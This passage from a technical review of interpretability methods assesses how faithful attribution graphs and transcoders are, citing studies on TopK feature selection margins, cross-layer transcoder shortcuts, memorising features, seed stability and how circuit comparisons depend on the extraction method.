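Interventions look more successful in the published case studies than in these numbers, partly because the case studies test coarser claims. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole supernode and checked only the direction of the effects. They also tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so they set the features to negative multiples of their original values. In the "DAG" acronym example, reversing the "say _A" supernode hardly affected the answer, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength.

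Results from other models also suggest that signs and rankings are more reliable than sizes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph of a conversation. On average, nearly 100% of them had the right sign, and at least 95% did in every graph. The correlation between edge weights and measured effects fell as conversations grew from two turns to six. The test left out weaker edges, where sign errors seem more likely.

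The size of an effect also depends on the kind of intervention. *FlyHack* (2026) studied a visual model constrained by a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, and replaced its connections one at a time. Attribution methods ranked the important connections highly whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value from another input, but the effect sizes they predicted were meaningful only for the replacement they were designed for. A graph that compares features against zero can therefore predict the wrong effect size when a researcher swaps in a value from another prompt, even if every edge is correct.

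### Features that switch on or off

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on the prompt. It therefore omits features that an intervention would activate, and those could counteract the change. It also omits features that matter because something suppressed them, such as the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding these suppressed features by looking for ones that a single ablation would activate, but this requires running many ablations.

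Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often interventions change which features are active. The experiments used pairs of residual-stream SAEs one layer apart. Most were TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep the k highest positive scores as activations, and set the rest to zero. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features.

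A feature's margin is how far its score must move before it enters or leaves the selection. In this invented example, k is 2, and removing an earlier feature lowers B's score by 0.2.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Standard prediction | Actual activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

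The standard graph predicts a small drop in B, but B drops out and C replaces it, even though C's score hasn't changed. Li measures error as the length of the difference between the predicted and actual changes, divided by the length of the actual change. The standard prediction has an error of 0.97, barely better than predicting no change, which always has an error of 1.

In the five public TopK pairs, setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases.

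Li's solution, the margin graph, uses the same slopes as the standard graph but adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, including inactive ones, and then selects the top k again. The result is exact if the block between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention. The table shows the median error of the standard graph, then that of the margin graph.

| SAE pair | Feature set to zero | Feature halved | Feature reduced by 10% |
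|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.739 → 0.121 | 0.702 → 0.042 | 0.017 → 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.774 → 0.032 | 0.759 → 0.016 | 0.007 → 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.075 → 0.022 | 0.027 → 0.011 | 0.003 → 0.002 |

The first row is for layers 3 and 4, and the ReLU pair is for the same layers in a version of the model trained on deduplicated text. A ReLU feature that crosses zero starts from a very small activation instead of jumping, so the standard graph is already fairly accurate. The JumpReLU features in the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues do jump when they cross their thresholds. But each has its own threshold, so a rise in one feature doesn't by itself turn another off, as it can with TopK, and the TopK figures may not apply to them.

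Most of the improvement comes from selecting the active features again. When Li kept the inactive features but compared all scores with the old cutoff, the pooled error over the three intervention strengths on the Pythia-70M pair was 0.516, against 0.033 for the margin graph. The margin graph's advantage disappears for large interventions. When Li removed all 16 active features at once, its error was 0.670, against 0.631 for the standard graph. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection kept the error at or below 0.124 for every number of features removed.

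The margin graph didn't save time in most of Li's tests either. On an A100 GPU, predicting 48 interventions took 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 2.93 milliseconds for running the block again each time. Recomputing is therefore the better choice for researchers who only want to know the new activations.

Li then tested whether the better predictions also explained the model's output better. For sentences that require a singular or plural verb, Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the model's verb preference with the actual change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the margin graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

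The margin graph did worse because selection exaggerates the change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps even if the model's own vector has barely moved. In the TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction from entering and leaving features typically changed by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's vector did. In the model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the test kept that error at its old value. Many of the switches therefore seem to change how the SAE represents the vector rather than what the model does.

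This also matters for paths through several layers. Li predicted activations two layers ahead by converting the intermediate prediction back into an activation vector, which gave an error of 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Computing the slope through both blocks directly in the residual stream gave an error of 0.053.

### Transcoders that skip a step

Even if every active feature is in the graph, the transcoder may have learned a different algorithm from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (February 2026) shows this with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true.

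The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph from this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer in one step, although the network computes it in two. Per-layer transcoders kept the two steps, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

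The training penalty helps explain why. A CLT's penalty depends mainly on how many features are active, so having an already active first-layer feature write to another layer adds little to it. The penalty uses the length of each feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes one unit to each of four layers, that length is √4 = 2, whereas the lengths for four separate features writing one unit each add up to 4. Shortcuts therefore give a lower training loss whenever they reconstruct the outputs equally well.

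Language models show signs of the same tendency. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B, CLT features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the direct contributions to the top logit, while with per-layer transcoders the contributions came from all depths.

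The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell". The CLT graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The per-layer graph also contained a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing this feature and a similar one changed "sell" to "selling", and also changed the verb form in a licence the researchers had made up. The model therefore seems to use a general step that the CLT graph omits. But nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the per-layer graph could be wrong in other ways.

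In an online discussion of the work, one reader said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than true and false. The researchers agreed that this test would be useful, and added that two algorithms can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as with two ways of multiplying numbers. Another reader thought the licence example might only show that this CLT had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the training penalty encourages such misses.

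They also proposed penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the √4 discount. A reader tried a version of this on Qwen3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shows that CLTs don't have to concentrate their features at the start. Its CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base has a fixed number of active features per token, which it can distribute across layers. It learned to use most of them in the intermediate layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, and its graphs had higher completeness and replacement scores than the alternatives. But a CLT could still do well on both scores while skipping steps.

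### Transcoders that memorise

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The transcoder normally learned this solution. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it was one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this input and wrote all three outputs at once. The original layer treats the three values independently and has no special mechanism for this combination.

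Such a feature gives correct outputs on the repeated input but wrong predictions when we change that input. Suppose the feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. At (1, 1, 1) it writes 1 to each. If we lower x₁ to 0.5, it writes 0.5 to all three, but in the original layer only the first output falls.

These features appeared when the training data contained repetition and the penalty rewarded sparsity, because one active feature could then replace three. Language models may also memorise repeated texts, and a feature for such a text would then be faithful to the model. It is hard to tell whether the model or the transcoder memorised the text.

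Olah suggests also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs. In the example, the slope of the second output with respect to x₁ should be zero, but the memorising feature makes it 1. Matching the slopes removed this feature in the toy model. However, a transcoder could match them without reproducing the layer's mechanism, by adding barely active features with large slopes. A perfect match might also be undesirable, because some slopes in a real model may be side effects of superposition. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

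Transcoders give some reason for optimism. As Olah points out, a transcoder that has to match the model after every layer has little room to use a different algorithm. A CLT has more room, because features from earlier layers can supply a later layer's output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared dictionaries on a model whose true features were known. The directions that transcoders wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for SAEs. Training on the layer's computation therefore brought the features closer to the true ones, though they were still far from exact.

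### A mechanism researchers already knew

Researchers can also check a graph against a mechanism already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

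The interpretability company trained a CLT with about 590,000 features. The CLT matched the model's next token 59% of the time. The graph for the 1711 prompt contained several features that are active before larger numbers and promote them, which broadly agrees with the earlier work. One of these features was also active before prices, percentages and measurements.

Other features fit less well. The strongest input to the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another, unexpected feature promoted even years after odd ones and was also active just before the second of two contrasting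 terms, as in "pros and cons".

Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, whereas the original study combined many, which may explain some of the differences. The comparison also relied on each feature's contribution to the logits, without intervening on the features. It shows that the CLT found relevant parts of a known mechanism, but not that its edges predict the effects of interventions.

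### Different training runs and extraction methods

If a graph describes the model, retraining the dictionary from a different random seed should give a similar graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counted a transcoder feature as stable if a second run contained a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors. Only about 22,000 features were stable in a dictionary of a million. In most settings, over half of the stable features corresponded to individual neurons in the original model. This strengthens the case for using neurons as nodes, since they don't depend on the dictionary's seed.

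SAEs have the same problem to a lesser extent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a large group of stable features and a smaller unstable group, and longer training did not remove the instability. Some unstable features had plausible descriptions, so a plausible description doesn't show that a feature would reappear.

Part of the disagreement comes from the cutoff for active features. Li rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of a few features from another. With all the features in the second graph, this recovered 85% of the first SAE's graph, measured by squared edge weights, but with only the active ones it recovered 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of this drop, compared with 11% for a random 10%. Two graphs can therefore look different because a connection runs through a feature just below the cutoff in one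 of them.

How researchers compare circuits can also change the conclusion. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They measured overlap by dividing the number of attention heads that appeared in both top-ten lists by the number that appeared in either.

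The overlap of 0.666 is weak evidence that the two models share much of their circuit, because it depended on how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program chose among them by their order in the model, so it tended to pick the same heads from both. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by the same scores.

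Other findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing the models for reinforcement learning, and repeated extractions ranked the resulting circuits by size in the same order. However, circuits of the same size can contain different parts. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the thresholds, how they break ties and a random baseline.

Circuits with different structures can also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but these edges were also useful for tokens of other frequencies. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences probably arose because the models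 have redundant connections and the extraction method keeps only some of them.

### What a passed test establishes

A successful intervention is evidence about the original model even though the feature comes from a transcoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones and the original model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A transcoder that badly misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. But the result can't show which of two mechanisms the model uses if both would respond identically to the tests.

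The successful swap shows that changing the model along those directions, at that strength and on that prompt, changes the answer as expected. It doesn't show that the graph contains every important path or correctly predicts the size of other changes' effects. It also doesn't confirm each edge on the path, because changing a feature alters everything it writes, not just what reaches one target.

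*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected edges, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. To test a particular edge, a researcher has to block the source's effect on one target while leaving its other effects in place, as Bushnaq and colleagues did when they cut edges in the LIB graphs.

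A test can still show what a group of nodes does, even if the circuit isn't unique. Sheng and Fu identified parts of the circuits for multi-step proofs that were absent from the circuits for the individual steps. Removing these parts from the 75%-sparse model lowered its accuracy on the multi-step proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the individual steps stayed at 99.5% or higher. The removed parts were therefore needed mainly to combine the steps, although another extraction might have produced different parts.
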